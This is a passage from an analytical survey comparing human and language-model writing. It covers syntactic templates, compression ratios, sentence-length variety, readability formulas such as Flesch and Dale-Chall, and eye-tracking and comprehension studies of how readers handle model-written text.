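| GPT-4o | 41 | 26 | 11 |
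| OLMo 7B | 41 | 25 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 43 | 29 | 43 |
| Llama 2 70B | 123 | 27 | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 151 | 24 | 30 |

For movies, GPT-4o, OLMo and Mistral used templates at almost the same rate as people, while the two large Llama models used three to four times as many. For news, every model used them at nearly twice the human rate or more. For medical summaries, which follow a strict format and so are expected to be repetitive, people used more templates than most of the models.

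Counting templates gives different results for a text with a few very common patterns and a text with many moderately common ones, so the researchers also compressed each collection's sequence of parts of speech with gzip, a file-compression program. The more repetitive a file, the more gzip can shrink it. A file that shrinks from 600 kilobytes to 100 has a compression ratio of 6.

| Task | Human summaries | Source texts | Models' summaries |
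| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movies | 5.31 | 5.82 | 6.11–6.87 |
| News | 5.33 | 5.54 | 5.59–6.65 |
| Medicine | 5.63 | 5.96 | 6.10–7.82 |

Every model had a higher compression ratio than both kinds of human text on all three tasks. Longer collections can also compress better, but the models' summaries had higher ratios than even the source texts they were meant to shorten. This is more convincing evidence of repeated structure than the 95 percent figure, though for news the least repetitive model scored only slightly higher than the source articles.

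Making word choice more random hardly affected the templates. When the researchers varied OLMo's temperature or top-p between 0.8 and 0.95, 96 to 98 percent of its movie summaries still contained a template. The ranges are narrow, but the result makes sense because a model can swap "poignant" for "moving" without changing the sentence's grammar.

OLMo's training data is public, so Shaib and colleagues could check where the templates came from. About 75 percent of OLMo's templates were among the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a large sample of its pretraining text, compared with 34 percent of other sequences from its output. Most of the templates therefore predate instruction tuning. Tuning could still change how often a model uses a pattern it has already learned, which would fit the sharp rise in participial clauses from base to tuned Llama models.

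### How sentences can become longer and less varied

The *Times* figures suggest how an average can rise while variety falls. In 2025, the journalists' sentences averaged 22.2 tokens, and 32 percent had 15 tokens or fewer. Suppose those short sentences averaged 9 tokens. The remaining 68 percent must then have averaged

(22.2 − 0.32 × 9) / 0.68 = 28.4 tokens.

Excluding sentences of 15 tokens or fewer raises the journalists' average from 22.2 to 28.4 tokens. Five of the six instruction-tuned models wrote hardly any sentences that short and averaged about 26 tokens, so their sentences above 15 tokens were probably shorter than the journalists'. Only Llama 3.3, which averaged 29.9, probably wrote longer ones. The models' higher average comes mostly from the lack of short sentences, which also makes their sentence lengths less varied.

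Average sentence length can also fall along with variety. The 2023 base models wrote shorter sentences on average than the journalists because they produced fewer very long ones. Producing fewer very short sentences also reduces variety, but it raises the average.

Sentences can become more complex on average while also becoming more alike in structure. This happens when a writer ends every sentence with the same kind of phrase, as in these two invented sentences: "The boat crossed the river, carrying two passengers. The wind crossed the valley, bending the trees." Each ending adds a clause and deepens the sentence's parse tree, which raises average complexity, but repeating the pattern reduces variety. Replacing the second sentence with "Nobody spoke" would lower the average and increase variety.

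## Flesch and Dale-Chall scores across corpora

Model-written English usually scores as harder to read than human-written English. The Flesch score depends on sentence length and syllables per word. In the English collections with enough data to separate the two, longer words account for nearly all of the gap, even though newer models often write longer sentences than people.

### The scores side by side

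Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether readers could spot AI-written survey answers. They scored ten human answers and ten AI-written ones with the Flesch and Dale-Chall formulas. Ju and colleagues calculated Flesch scores for millions of news and Wikipedia articles and for versions that Llama models wrote from the same openings. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, gathered about three million texts from twelve models.

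Two more collections come from research on detecting AI-written text. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers eight languages, and *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) covers Hindi. *When Students Write with AI* (Yang and Lin, 2026) compares three papers by experts with three pieces of student writing done with AI.

| Study | Genre | Models | Flesch, people | Flesch, models | Texts, people / models |
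| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lebrun and colleagues | Questionnaire answers | GPT-3.5 (June 2023), reworded by a second tool | 80.1 (Dale-Chall 6.5) | 39.2 (Dale-Chall 10.1) | 10 / 10 |
| Ju and colleagues | News | Llama 2 70B (2023) | 48.2 | 43.4 | 561,167 / 708,011 |
| Ju and colleagues | News | Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 48.2 | 39.5 | 561,167 / 702,530 |
| Ju and colleagues | Wikipedia | Llama 2 70B (2023) | 50.0 | 40.8 | 3,829,535 / 6,601,865 |
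| Smith and colleagues | School essays (people), mixed requests (models) | Twelve models (2023–2024) | Highest, shown only in a chart | Lower, shown only in a chart | 25,000 / 250,750 per model |
| Wu and colleagues | Six genres in eight languages | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max (2024–2025) | 55.5 | 48.8 | 144,000 / 144,000 |
| Agrahari and colleagues | Four genres in Hindi | Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 (2025) | 53.2 | 58.4–80.3 | 83,900 / 503,400 in the full collection |
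| Yang and Lin | Engineering papers and a thesis | Students using unnamed AI tools | 38.1–45.7 | 16.1–22.3 | 3 / 3 |

A higher Flesch score means easier text, while a higher Dale-Chall score means harder text. Human writing scored as easier than model writing in every row except the Hindi one. In the studies that give averages, the gap ranges from 5 to 41 points. Only Lebrun and colleagues report Dale-Chall scores, so the Dale-Chall evidence comes from 20 short passages.

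### Why word length matters so much

An extra 0.2 syllables per word lowers the Flesch score by about 17 points. A writer who kept the same kinds of words would have to add about 17 words to every sentence to lower it as much, because each extra word costs only about 1 point. In a 20-word sentence, 0.2 syllables per word is only four extra syllables. Here is an invented example:

> The old boat took us over the wide river in the rain, and we were cold when we got home.

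This sentence has 20 words and 22 syllables and scores 93.5. Changing "old boat took" to "ancient vessel carried" and "cold" to "frozen" raises the syllable count to 26 and lowers the score to 76.6. Few adults would find the new version much harder. The sentence would need about 37 words to score that low with the original mix of short words.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade uses the same two quantities but gives sentence length more weight. An extra 0.2 syllables per word adds 2.4 grades, about the same as adding 6 words per sentence. Two sets of texts can therefore score very differently on one formula and almost the same on the other.

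Dale-Chall measures sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words, but not syllables. Adding ten words to the average sentence raises the score by 0.5, the same as raising the share of unfamiliar words by about 3 percentage points. If a model used long but familiar words, its text could score as much harder to read than human text on Flesch but no harder on Dale-Chall.

### News and Wikipedia

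Ju and colleagues report both the average Flesch score and the average Flesch-Kincaid grade of each group of articles. Because both formulas combine words per sentence (L) and syllables per word (S), the two averages are enough to estimate L and S. People's news articles averaged 48.2 on Flesch and 12.6 on Flesch-Kincaid, so

206.835 − 1.015L − 84.6S = 48.2

0.39L + 11.8S − 15.59 = 12.6.

The solution is L = 24.4 and S = 1.58. The table gives the results of the same calculation for the other groups.

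| Text | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Words per sentence (estimated) | Syllables per word (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News, people | 12.6 | 24.4 | 1.58 |
| News, Llama 2 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 1.67 |
| News, Llama 3.3 | 13.8 | 24.4 | 1.69 |
| Wikipedia, people | 10.8 | 18.2 | 1.64 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 1.73 |

In news, Llama 3.3's sentences were about as long as people's, but its words averaged a tenth of a syllable more, which accounts for the whole 8.7-point gap between their Flesch scores. On Wikipedia, Llama 2's longer words account for about 8 of the 9 points between its score and people's. Llama 2 also used longer words in news, but its shorter sentences offset about 2 points of the difference.

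These estimates give every article equal weight and assume that the software used the standard formulas. In the study's direct count across parsed sentences, Llama 3.3's news sentences are about 3 words longer than people's. Even that difference would lower the Flesch score by only 3 points.

Llama 2's news articles were 4.8 points harder than people's on Flesch but only 0.1 of a grade harder on Flesch-Kincaid, partly because Flesch-Kincaid gives more weight to sentence length. A few extreme human articles probably contributed too. The human news scores had a standard deviation of 24.9 on Flesch, about twice that of either Llama model. The researchers calculated readability without first removing lists and fragments, so a long list counted as one sentence could push an article's Flesch score far below zero.

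Medians reduce the influence of such articles. In news, the median Flesch score was 50.4 for people, 43.2 for Llama 2 and 39.4 for Llama 3.3. Llama 2 scored 7.2 points below people by median, compared with 4.8 by average, and Llama 3.3 scored 11.0 points below, compared with 8.7. Llama 2's median Flesch-Kincaid grade was also a full grade higher than people's. The averages therefore probably understate how much harder to read the models' typical news article scored than people's.

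In the Wikipedia comparison, Ju and colleagues scored only articles of more than 100 words, which seems to have removed about 40 percent of the human articles. Nearly all the models' versions stayed in because they were much longer. The model average therefore includes many articles on subjects missing from the human average. Scoring only the pairs in which both versions passed 100 words would remove this mismatch.

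A third formula, Spache, showed almost no gap between human and model text. Like Dale-Chall, it combines sentence length with the share of words missing from a list, in this case words that children know by fourth grade. Higher scores mean harder text. Human-written news articles averaged 8.1, compared with 7.7 for Llama 2's and 8.0 for Llama 3.3's. On Wikipedia, people and Llama 2 both averaged 7.6.

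The models' longer words may therefore have been no less familiar than the words people used. But the Spache formula is meant for young children's books, and its word list omits much of the vocabulary of any adult news article, so it may be too imprecise to distinguish two kinds of adult prose. Dale-Chall uses a longer list and would be a better test, but Ju and colleagues don't report Dale-Chall scores.

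The models' answers had a lower average Flesch-Kincaid grade than the human answers, meaning they scored as easier to read, in one English genre, "Explain Like I'm Five" questions. The prompt had asked for that style, though.

### Expert papers and student papers

Yang and Lin's comparison, published in November 2026, is very small, but it clearly shows the effect of word length. They teach power electronics and academic writing, and had noticed their students' prose becoming harder to read. They compared three expert papers from before generative AI with three recent pieces that students wrote with AI: a journal paper, a conference paper and an undergraduate thesis.

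The experts averaged 41.4 on Flesch and the students 19.3. Sentence length accounts for less than 1 point of that 22-point gap, since the experts averaged 16.1 words per sentence and the students 16.9. The rest comes from syllables per word, which ranged from 1.73 to 1.80 for the experts and from 1.97 to 2.06 for the students. One expert's paper averaged 20.3 words per sentence, more than any student sample, but still scored 38.1, compared with 22.3 for the best student sample.

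Yang and Lin give examples of the wording behind such scores. One student paper described a "requirement-to-check-to-decision loop," which the teachers say is an engineering design workflow. The plainer phrase isn't made of short words either, so the correction wouldn't necessarily improve the Flesch score, but it gives the reader a term that engineers already use.

The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from AI. Experts may write more plainly than students whether or not the students use AI, and the study includes no student writing done without it. The teachers also chose samples to illustrate problems they had seen. Comparing the students' own drafts with the versions they revised using AI would separate the effect of the tool from the effect of inexperience.

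### Ten answers about a robot

The largest gap in English comes from the questionnaire study. Lebrun and colleagues took their human texts from an earlier experiment on how people respond to robots. In one scenario, a sales robot offers a $5,000 used car for $700, and participants decide whether to buy it and explain why. The researchers chose the ten longest of the 401 explanations, which averaged 58 words.

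They then gave ChatGPT the same scenarios, told it to play a participant and asked for answers of the same length. They also wanted to know whether such answers could get past AI detectors, so they ran ChatGPT's text through Undetectable.AI, a tool that rewords AI text to disguise it, using its "University" readability setting.

The score of 39.2 therefore belongs to text that a second program had rewritten for university-level readers. The rewriting raised the average length from 59 to 71 words, and a grammar checker that had found no mistakes in ChatGPT's original answers found 13 in the rewritten ones. The study gives no readability scores for the original answers, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 41-point gap the second program caused.

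Sentence length can't explain a gap that large, because that would require about 40 extra words per sentence, and the AI answers averaged only 71 words in total. The tool also left some very short sentences, including one that was just "Therefore." If sentence lengths were equal, the gap would correspond to nearly half a syllable more per word.

If sentence lengths were equal, a Dale-Chall gap of 3.6 points would mean, under the usual weights, that the share of unfamiliar words was about 23 percentage points higher in the AI answers. If the AI sentences were 20 words longer, the share would still be about 16 points higher. The AI answers therefore differed from people's in word familiarity as well as word length.

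The 95 percent confidence interval for the Flesch gap runs from 31 to 51 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten pairs. But all ten pairs come from one experiment, one model and one rewriting setting, so they are a poor basis for estimating how ChatGPT scores in general on either formula.

### Three million texts on different subjects

Smith and colleagues had far more text, but their human and model texts were mostly about different things. The human texts come from PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays that American students in grades 6 to 12 wrote on 15 prompts. The models answered those 15 prompts and 5,000 others from Stanford Alpaca, a set of varied instructions, such as requests to explain, generate or rewrite text. Each model answered every prompt 50 times, so only 750 of its 250,750 texts, or 0.3 percent, answered the shared prompts.

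The human essays had the highest Flesch score and Gemma 7B's texts the lowest. Smith and colleagues conclude that human writing tends to be simpler and more accessible. Their figures for a few of the writers show how much word length differed.

| Writer | One-syllable words | Words of three or more syllables | Unique-word ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 78.9% | 5.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7% | 12.5% | 61.2% |
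| GPT-4 | 66.4% | 13.3% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.6% | 16.6% | 71.8% |

If long words are counted as three syllables and all other words of more than one syllable as two, people averaged about 1.26 syllables per word and the twelve models averaged 1.45 to 1.56. At equal sentence length, that difference lowers the models' Flesch scores by 16 to 25 points relative to people's.

But a seventh-grader arguing about a school rule would use shorter words than an adult explaining artificial intelligence, so this gap could appear even between two human writers. The collection confounds the type of writer, human or model, with subject and age. The researchers could remove the difference in subject with data they already have, by comparing the 25,000 essays with the 750 texts that each model wrote on the same prompts, but they would still be comparing schoolchildren with models trained largely on adult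 writing.

Their classifiers show how different the subjects were. One that used only which words a text contained scored 0.99 out of 1 at recognizing human texts but only 0.47 at recognizing GPT-4's. Human texts were probably easy to recognize partly because they covered only 15 subjects, so a classifier could do well by learning words from those prompts without learning anything about human style.

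The unique-word ratios have the same problem, and differences in text length make it worse. Many of the Alpaca requests probably called for short answers, and Smith and colleagues capped GPT-4's output at 250 tokens and most other models' at 512. The students had no such limit.

Under Heaps' law, with β at 0.595, a writer whose type-token ratio is 43 percent would reach Llama 3 8B's 61 percent in a text about 2.4 times shorter. Short answers could also explain GPT-4's ratio of 86 percent, twice people's 43 percent. In the essay study by Kendro and colleagues, GPT-4 used 263 types in 543 words, a ratio of 48 percent. With the same β, its ratio would reach 86 percent in an answer of about 130 words.

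The table in Smith and colleagues doesn't give the average length of each writer's texts, so readers can't correct for length. The article reports that GPT-4's texts took the longest to read, which is odd because GPT-4 had the lowest cap.

A separate "lexical diversity" score is even harder to interpret. It is 0.1 for people and 1.3 to 6.1 for the models, and the article doesn't define it. Values this low look like type-token ratios, in percent, for many texts joined together. If the researchers pooled the answers to each prompt, a human pool contained about 1,667 essays and a model's pool 50 answers. Heaps' law would then make the human ratio about four times lower (33.3^0.405 = 4.1), even if people and models wrote texts of equal length and varied their vocabulary equally. The article also reports GPT-3.5's score as 3.5 in the text but 5.9 in the table. These figures shouldn't count as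 evidence that models use a richer vocabulary.

### Differences between genres

Wu and colleagues matched their human and model texts more carefully, by subject and genre. They collected 3,000 human texts in each of six genres and eight languages, all from before ChatGPT's release. A model summarized each text in one sentence, and then a model wrote a new text in the same genre from that summary. The Flesch gap was 6.7 points, much smaller than in the questionnaire study.

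Novels scored as the easiest of the six genres and academic writing as the hardest. Wu and colleagues chart these differences without giving the averages, but human scores in the other studies show how large such differences can be. They range from 38.1 for one of the engineering papers to 80.1 for the questionnaire answers, and this 42-point span is slightly larger than the largest gap between people and models. A researcher who compared one writer's stories with another's technical reports could therefore find a large gap even if the two writers would score the same in any given genre.

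The study also includes human texts that Qwen-Max polished, expanded or condensed. These averaged 53.3 on Flesch, compared with 55.5 for the untouched human texts and 48.8 for texts that models wrote from a summary. The revisions therefore lowered the average score by 2.2 points, although Wu and colleagues describe the collaboration as restoring readability. This drop is about a third of the gap between the untouched and fully model-written texts, perhaps because a model that revises a text keeps many of the author's words.

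All these averages combine eight languages, and the researchers used the English version of the Flesch formula for all of them. Arabic and Russian scored as surprisingly easy, while German and Portuguese scored as hard. Russian words tend to have more syllables than English ones, so a correct count should have made Russian look harder. The software may have counted syllables by looking for Latin vowels, and so missed most syllables in other alphabets.

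The standard deviation of the scores was about 31 for both human-written and model-written text, compared with 13 for human-written English Wikipedia articles. Much of that variation probably comes from differences between languages. The 6.7-point gap is therefore a weak estimate of the gap in English, and separate averages for the 18,000 human-written and 18,000 model-written English texts would be more useful.

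### An English formula applied to Hindi

In the Hindi study, from October 2026, text from all eight models scored as easier to read than human-written text on Flesch. The table shows scores for the human-written text and six of the models. On the Fog index, a higher score means the text is harder to read.

| Writer | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Flesch | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
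| People | 26.6 | 1.50 | 53.2 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 | 27.9 | 1.38 | 58.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.1 | 1.36 | 61.1 | 10.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.3 | 1.43 | 62.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama | 19.6 | 1.46 | 63.8 | 9.1 |
| Mistral | 40.1 | 1.02 | 79.6 | 16.7 |
| Sarvam-1 | 26.5 | 1.12 | 80.3 | 11.1 |

Agrahari and colleagues appear to have used the English weights. Putting the averages for the human-written text into the English formula gives 52.9, almost exactly the reported score. The English weights describe how hard English passages were for American readers, so a score of 53 doesn't correspond to any known level of difficulty in Hindi.

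The direction of the gap could still be informative. Six of the eight models wrote shorter sentences and used fewer syllables per word than people. Any formula that treats long sentences and long words as harder would rate those models' text as easier than the human text, whatever its weights. GPT-5 wrote slightly longer sentences with shorter words, but its text would stop rating as easier only if the formula weighted sentence length, relative to word length, about eight times as heavily as the English formula does.

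The counts are less trustworthy. Mistral's 1.02 syllables per word would mean that almost all its words had one syllable, but everyday Hindi words such as *pani* (water) and *kitab* (book) have two. For Sarvam-1, the study reports an average word length of 1.5 characters. These two models have the highest Flesch scores, probably because of counting errors. On the Fog index, Mistral's text scores as much harder to read than human-written text.

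Some of the reported numbers also conflict with one another. Sarvam-1's averages should produce a Flesch score of about 85, but the reported score is 80, and the scores for Gemini and GPT-5 are also several points off. Dividing Mistral's average number of words per text by its average number of sentences gives about 13 words per sentence, a third of the 40 in the readability table. Averaging the words per sentence of each text can give a different result from dividing the two averages, but such a large difference suggests that the software did not reliably detect where sentences ended.

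The human texts were also much shorter, averaging 29 words and 1.15 sentences, while the averages for the models ranged from 115 to 773 words. The collection includes news, Wikipedia articles and essays, but such a low average suggests that most of the human texts in this comparison are short answers to questions. A person's answer written as one long sentence will score as harder to read than a model's answer spread over ten sentences.

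Agrahari and colleagues use Flesch, Fog and SMOG for their comparison, all of which come from research on English. Their references include 2012 work by other researchers that proposed readability measures for Hindi. To find out whether the models' Hindi is really simpler, researchers could check the syllable counts by hand and then use a Hindi measure to score human and model-written answers of similar length.

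## Whether readers find model-written text harder

The readability gap between model-written and human-written English appears even in very short texts. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that models' short summaries of scientific papers scored as harder than people's on every formula it used, including Dale-Chall. But these formulas only predict how hard readers will find a text, and many of the gaps are modest. In Ju and colleagues' study, for example, news articles by people and by Llama 3.3 both had average Flesch scores between 30 and 50, a range that *Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?* (Farajidizaji, Raina and Gales, 2023) classes as "difficult to read" and suited to college students.

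### How well the formulas predict difficulty

The creators of the classic readability formulas gave passages to native English speakers, tested their comprehension and chose the weights that best predicted the results. Flesch had doubts about this method. He wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read a text would be far better than children's test answers, but that no such data existed (quoted in Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025, *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*).

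*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) used Kendall's tau to compare the formulas with difficulty labels in five sets of English texts. Tau compares texts two at a time. It is 1 if the formula always ranks the pair in the same order as the labels, and about 0 if it does no better than chance. The table leaves out minus signs because every result was in the expected direction.

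| Texts | Flesch reading ease | Dale-Chall | Number of difficult words | Llama 3.3 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| CLEAR (stories and informational texts) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Explanations by GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Explanations by people | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| School science materials | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

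A tau of 0.37 on CLEAR means the formula put a little over two-thirds of the pairs in the right order, compared with half by chance. On three of the five sets, counting difficult words worked better than either formula. Llama 3.3's judgments of each text's level did better than both formulas on all five.

The labels don't all measure the same thing. CLEAR's labels come from about 111,000 judgments of which of two texts was easier. The school materials are labeled with the grade they were written for, and the scientific summaries with the level the writer was aiming at. These sets also cover a wide range of reading levels, from first grade to twelfth in one case, so ranking two adult news articles on the same subject should be harder.

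Gruteke Klein and colleagues ran a test closer to that situation. They tracked the eye movements of 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers, reading 30 *Guardian* articles. Each paragraph came in two versions, the original and one that experienced language teachers had simplified. They then checked whether larger differences in a readability formula's score between the two versions went with larger differences in how people read them, measured by time spent on each word, words skipped and jumps back to earlier words.

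The correlations were low, and many weren't statistically significant. Dale-Chall was one of the two best traditional formulas, probably because its scores closely follow word length. Asking GPT-5 and other recent models to grade the text didn't work any better. The formulas seemed to work better on different articles than on two versions of the same article, which suggests the scores partly reflect the topic.

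Nearly all the simplified paragraphs should be easier than the originals, so a formula could identify the easier version almost every time and still get a low correlation in this test by misjudging how much easier it was. The results therefore cast more doubt on the size of a gap between two scores than on which text the formula rates as easier.

### What the formulas leave out

Flesch and Dale-Chall scores don't depend on the order of ideas or on layout. Reversing the order of a story's sentences leaves both scores unchanged, although readers would read the ending first. A page with headings and bullet points can get the same score as a solid block of text.

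They also don't account for what readers already know. In one experiment in *Know Your Audience* (2024), people rated machine-written summaries at three levels of complexity. Readers who knew least about the topic rated the simplest version 1.65 higher for ease of reading than the most complex. For readers at the fourth of five levels of familiarity, the difference was close to zero (−0.05), so a single score can't describe both groups.

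Belem and colleagues also studied why readers judged 90 of GPT-4's explanations to be at elementary, high school or graduate level. Readers cited wording most often, which supports the use of vocabulary in readability formulas. But they also often cited examples and analogies when they chose the elementary level, and where the topic usually falls in the curriculum when they chose a higher level. An explanation that clarifies a hard idea with a good comparison may have longer sentences and therefore a worse Flesch score.

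### Surprisal

In the eye-tracking study, the best overall predictor of reading ease was surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to the word. In the earlier example, a model gave "slow" a probability of 0.6 after "The boat was," and "late" 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.74 and 3.32 bits. People generally spend longer on words with higher surprisal.

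A rare word can have low surprisal when the context makes it likely. Suppose "estuary" makes up one in every million words of English. Without any context, its surprisal is about 20 bits. After "The river widens and meets the sea at its," a model might give it a probability of 0.25, which lowers its surprisal to 2 bits. Dale-Chall counts "estuary" as unfamiliar in both cases.

Word length and frequency also predicted reading ease well. Model-written text tends to use longer words, which should slow reading, but it may also be more predictable, which should speed reading up.

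### Predicted reading times for 496 news articles

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues estimated the combined effect in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (October 2026). They asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles, ten by each of 50 authors, in its own words with the same facts. The model refused four because of sensitive content, leaving 496 pairs. This design avoids the mismatched subjects of the large collections, and it uses a much newer model than most of the studies so far.

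Tracking people's eyes over nearly a thousand articles would be expensive, so the researchers trained a program to predict how long readers would spend on each word. They started with RoBERTa, a small language model, and trained it further on eye-movement recordings of native speakers reading *Guardian* articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedia texts. The program learned the average time readers had looked at each of about 79,000 words in context.

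| Measure | Original articles | GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 511.2 | 496.4 | −2.7% |
| Characters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Average word frequency | 0.00726 | 0.00669 | −7.6% |
| MTLD | 103.0 | 134.7 | +31.8% |
| Surprisal | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |

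The rewrites had a more varied vocabulary than the originals, just as ChatGPT's essays had a more varied one than people's. The words in the rewrites were longer and less common but easier to predict from context. The program predicted that readers would spend slightly longer on each word of a rewrite but finish the article about a second and a half sooner.

That is a very small difference for a two-minute article. It would probably have looked larger in Flesch scores. At roughly three letters per syllable, the extra 0.3 characters per word add about 0.1 syllables, which would lower the Flesch score by 8 points if sentence length stayed the same. The gap between news articles by Llama 3.3 and by people is about that size.

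The per-word increase is also small compared with the effect deliberate simplification can have. In the eye-tracking study, native speakers read the teachers' simplified versions 12 ms per word faster, and second-language readers read them 32 ms per word faster. GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites added 3.5 ms per word, though this figure is predicted rather than measured.

Cekini and colleagues describe a trade-off in which shorter texts take more effort per word to read. The articles that the model shortened most tended to have the largest increases in predicted time per word (a rank correlation of −0.46 between the change in word count and the change in time per word). But the average time per word can rise without any word becoming harder. The rewrites were about 15 words shorter and 1.5 seconds faster to read, or roughly 100 ms for each word removed. Only deleting 15 words that are read quickly,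 such as "the" and "of", from an article would produce almost the same figures.

The model must also have used longer words, since the rewrites had fewer words but about 3 percent more letters in total. Still, time per word is a poor measure of effort when the number of words changes, and total time is closer to what a reader would notice.

### Can predictions this uncertain reveal a small difference?

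No one read the rewrites, so their reading times are the program's estimates. On texts not used to train the program, its estimates of the average time per word were off by 15.0 ms for *Guardian* articles and 16.1 ms for passages from a separate study. Both errors are more than four times the 3.5 ms difference between the originals and the rewrites.

For any one pair, then, the prediction is nearly useless. An average over 496 pairs can be much more precise. If the program overestimates the time for an article full of company names, it will probably overestimate it for the rewrite too, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the error. Random errors also tend to cancel out. Suppose the errors on the two versions were completely unrelated. An average error of 15 ms corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 ms for one text, if the errors follow a bell curve, and about 27 ms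 for the difference between two. The uncertainty in the average over 496 pairs would be

27 / √496 ≈ 1.2 ms.

The 3.5 ms difference is about three times that, so random error is an unlikely explanation.

Averaging over more pairs doesn't remove an error that affects one kind of text more than the other. The program learned only from human-written text. If it added 12 ms too much reading time per letter, the extra 0.3 letters per word would account for the whole difference. Smaller errors in how it handles length, rarity and predictability could together have the same effect.

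The program's predictions for the original news articles give some reason to worry about such errors. It predicted about 230 ms per word, while actual readers averaged 193 and 200 ms on the two test sets. The articles may be slower to read than the test texts, or the program may be less accurate on the articles.

The links between features and predicted time have a similar weakness. Pairs with a larger increase in word length tended to have a larger increase in predicted time (a correlation of 0.59), as did pairs with a larger increase in surprisal (0.44). These correlations are evidence about readers only if the program responds to text as readers do.

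The researchers calculated surprisal with another language model, OPT-125M. Language models learn from similar material, so one model's phrasing may be more predictable to another model than to a person.

Researchers could test some of this with *EMTeC*, a collection of eye movements recorded while people read machine-written texts, though the texts came from older models such as Phi-2 and Mistral. If the program's predictions were consistently too high or too low for those texts compared with human-written ones, the size of the error would show whether 3.5 ms is meaningful. A more direct test would be to have people read a sample of the 496 pairs.

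### What readers say about clarity

Experiments in which people read both kinds of text give little evidence that model-written prose feels harder to read. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants found the human-written text in a pair easier to read only about 30 percent of the time.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* asked 20 language-processing researchers to compare passages from papers in their field with versions that GPT-3.5 had revised. Two people judged each of the 200 pairs. On a scale from −2 (strongly preferring the model's version) to 2 (strongly preferring the original), the average was −0.44 for clarity, −0.25 for excitement, −0.12 for authenticity and −0.08 for trustworthiness. Readers tended to find the model's versions clearer even though the revisions generally made words longer. But these readers were experts in the subject,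 so they may not have found long technical words much harder to read.

Newer models have also done well at revising difficult documents. In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models*, ten readers rated the comprehensibility of the original forms at 2.93 on average, GPT-5's versions at 3.76 and Grok-4's at 3.69. *Reader's digest version of scientific writing* compared AI summaries with medical students' summaries and found no significant difference in rated readability (3.68 and 3.58 out of 5, respectively). With only 57 ratings, the study could have missed a difference of half a point.

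Readers' opinions of AI writing don't always match their reactions to it. In interviews afterward, five of the language-processing researchers were generally negative about AI writing, although the ratings as a whole favored it. Participants in the detection experiment tended to assume, often wrongly, that the more readable text was the human one.

### What readers understand

A reader can find a text clear and still misunderstand it, so comprehension tests are better evidence. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google ran the largest, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Gemini, or both. The 31 texts covered subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and the researchers excluded people who had studied the subject.

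Readers of the originals answered 44.3 percent of the questions correctly, and readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2 percent correctly. Each question had five options, so random guessing would average 20 percent. The overall gain was still about 4 percentage points when people couldn't look back at the text. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles and much smaller in most other subjects. Readers of the simplified versions also rated the task as easier, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

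This shows that a model can make hard text easier to read when asked to. It is weak evidence of how models write by default, because the researchers had refined the instructions through 824 automated rounds, scoring each version for readability and accuracy.

Two studies of GPT-4 used simpler instructions and reached different conclusions. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared short summaries that scientists had written for the journal *PNAS* with summaries that GPT-4 wrote from the same papers' abstracts. Both sets were very hard to read by the Flesch formula, with average scores of 17.6 for GPT-4's summaries and 12.9 for the scientists'. In the comprehension experiment, 250 people each read five summaries. They rated GPT-4's about 1.1 points clearer on a seven-point scale, and their own accounts of the research were more accurate after reading them (0.92 against 0.72 on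 the study's scale). Their multiple-choice answers didn't differ significantly.

Markowitz chose the 20 pairs in which GPT-4's advantage in common words was greatest, so the results probably overstate the benefit for a typical paper. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also graded the readers' accounts, and might have given higher grades to people who repeated GPT-4's phrasing. Human graders could check this.

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, found that readers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading summaries written by people than after reading GPT-4's. The study used 50 biomedical abstracts, each with one plain-language summary by a person and six by GPT-4, written under different instructions. All six kinds of GPT-4 summary scored as easier than the human ones on Flesch-Kincaid and two other formulas.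 The 150 readers, who had no medical training, rated the human and GPT-4 summaries about equally simple and coherent. How much they could recall in their own words didn't differ significantly.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 saw only the abstract, while people writing plain-language summaries often add definitions and context that the abstract lacks. Readers who thought a summary gave useful background tended to answer more questions correctly. Readers who rated a summary as simpler also tended to answer more correctly, but the link was slightly weaker (0.037, versus 0.045 for background).

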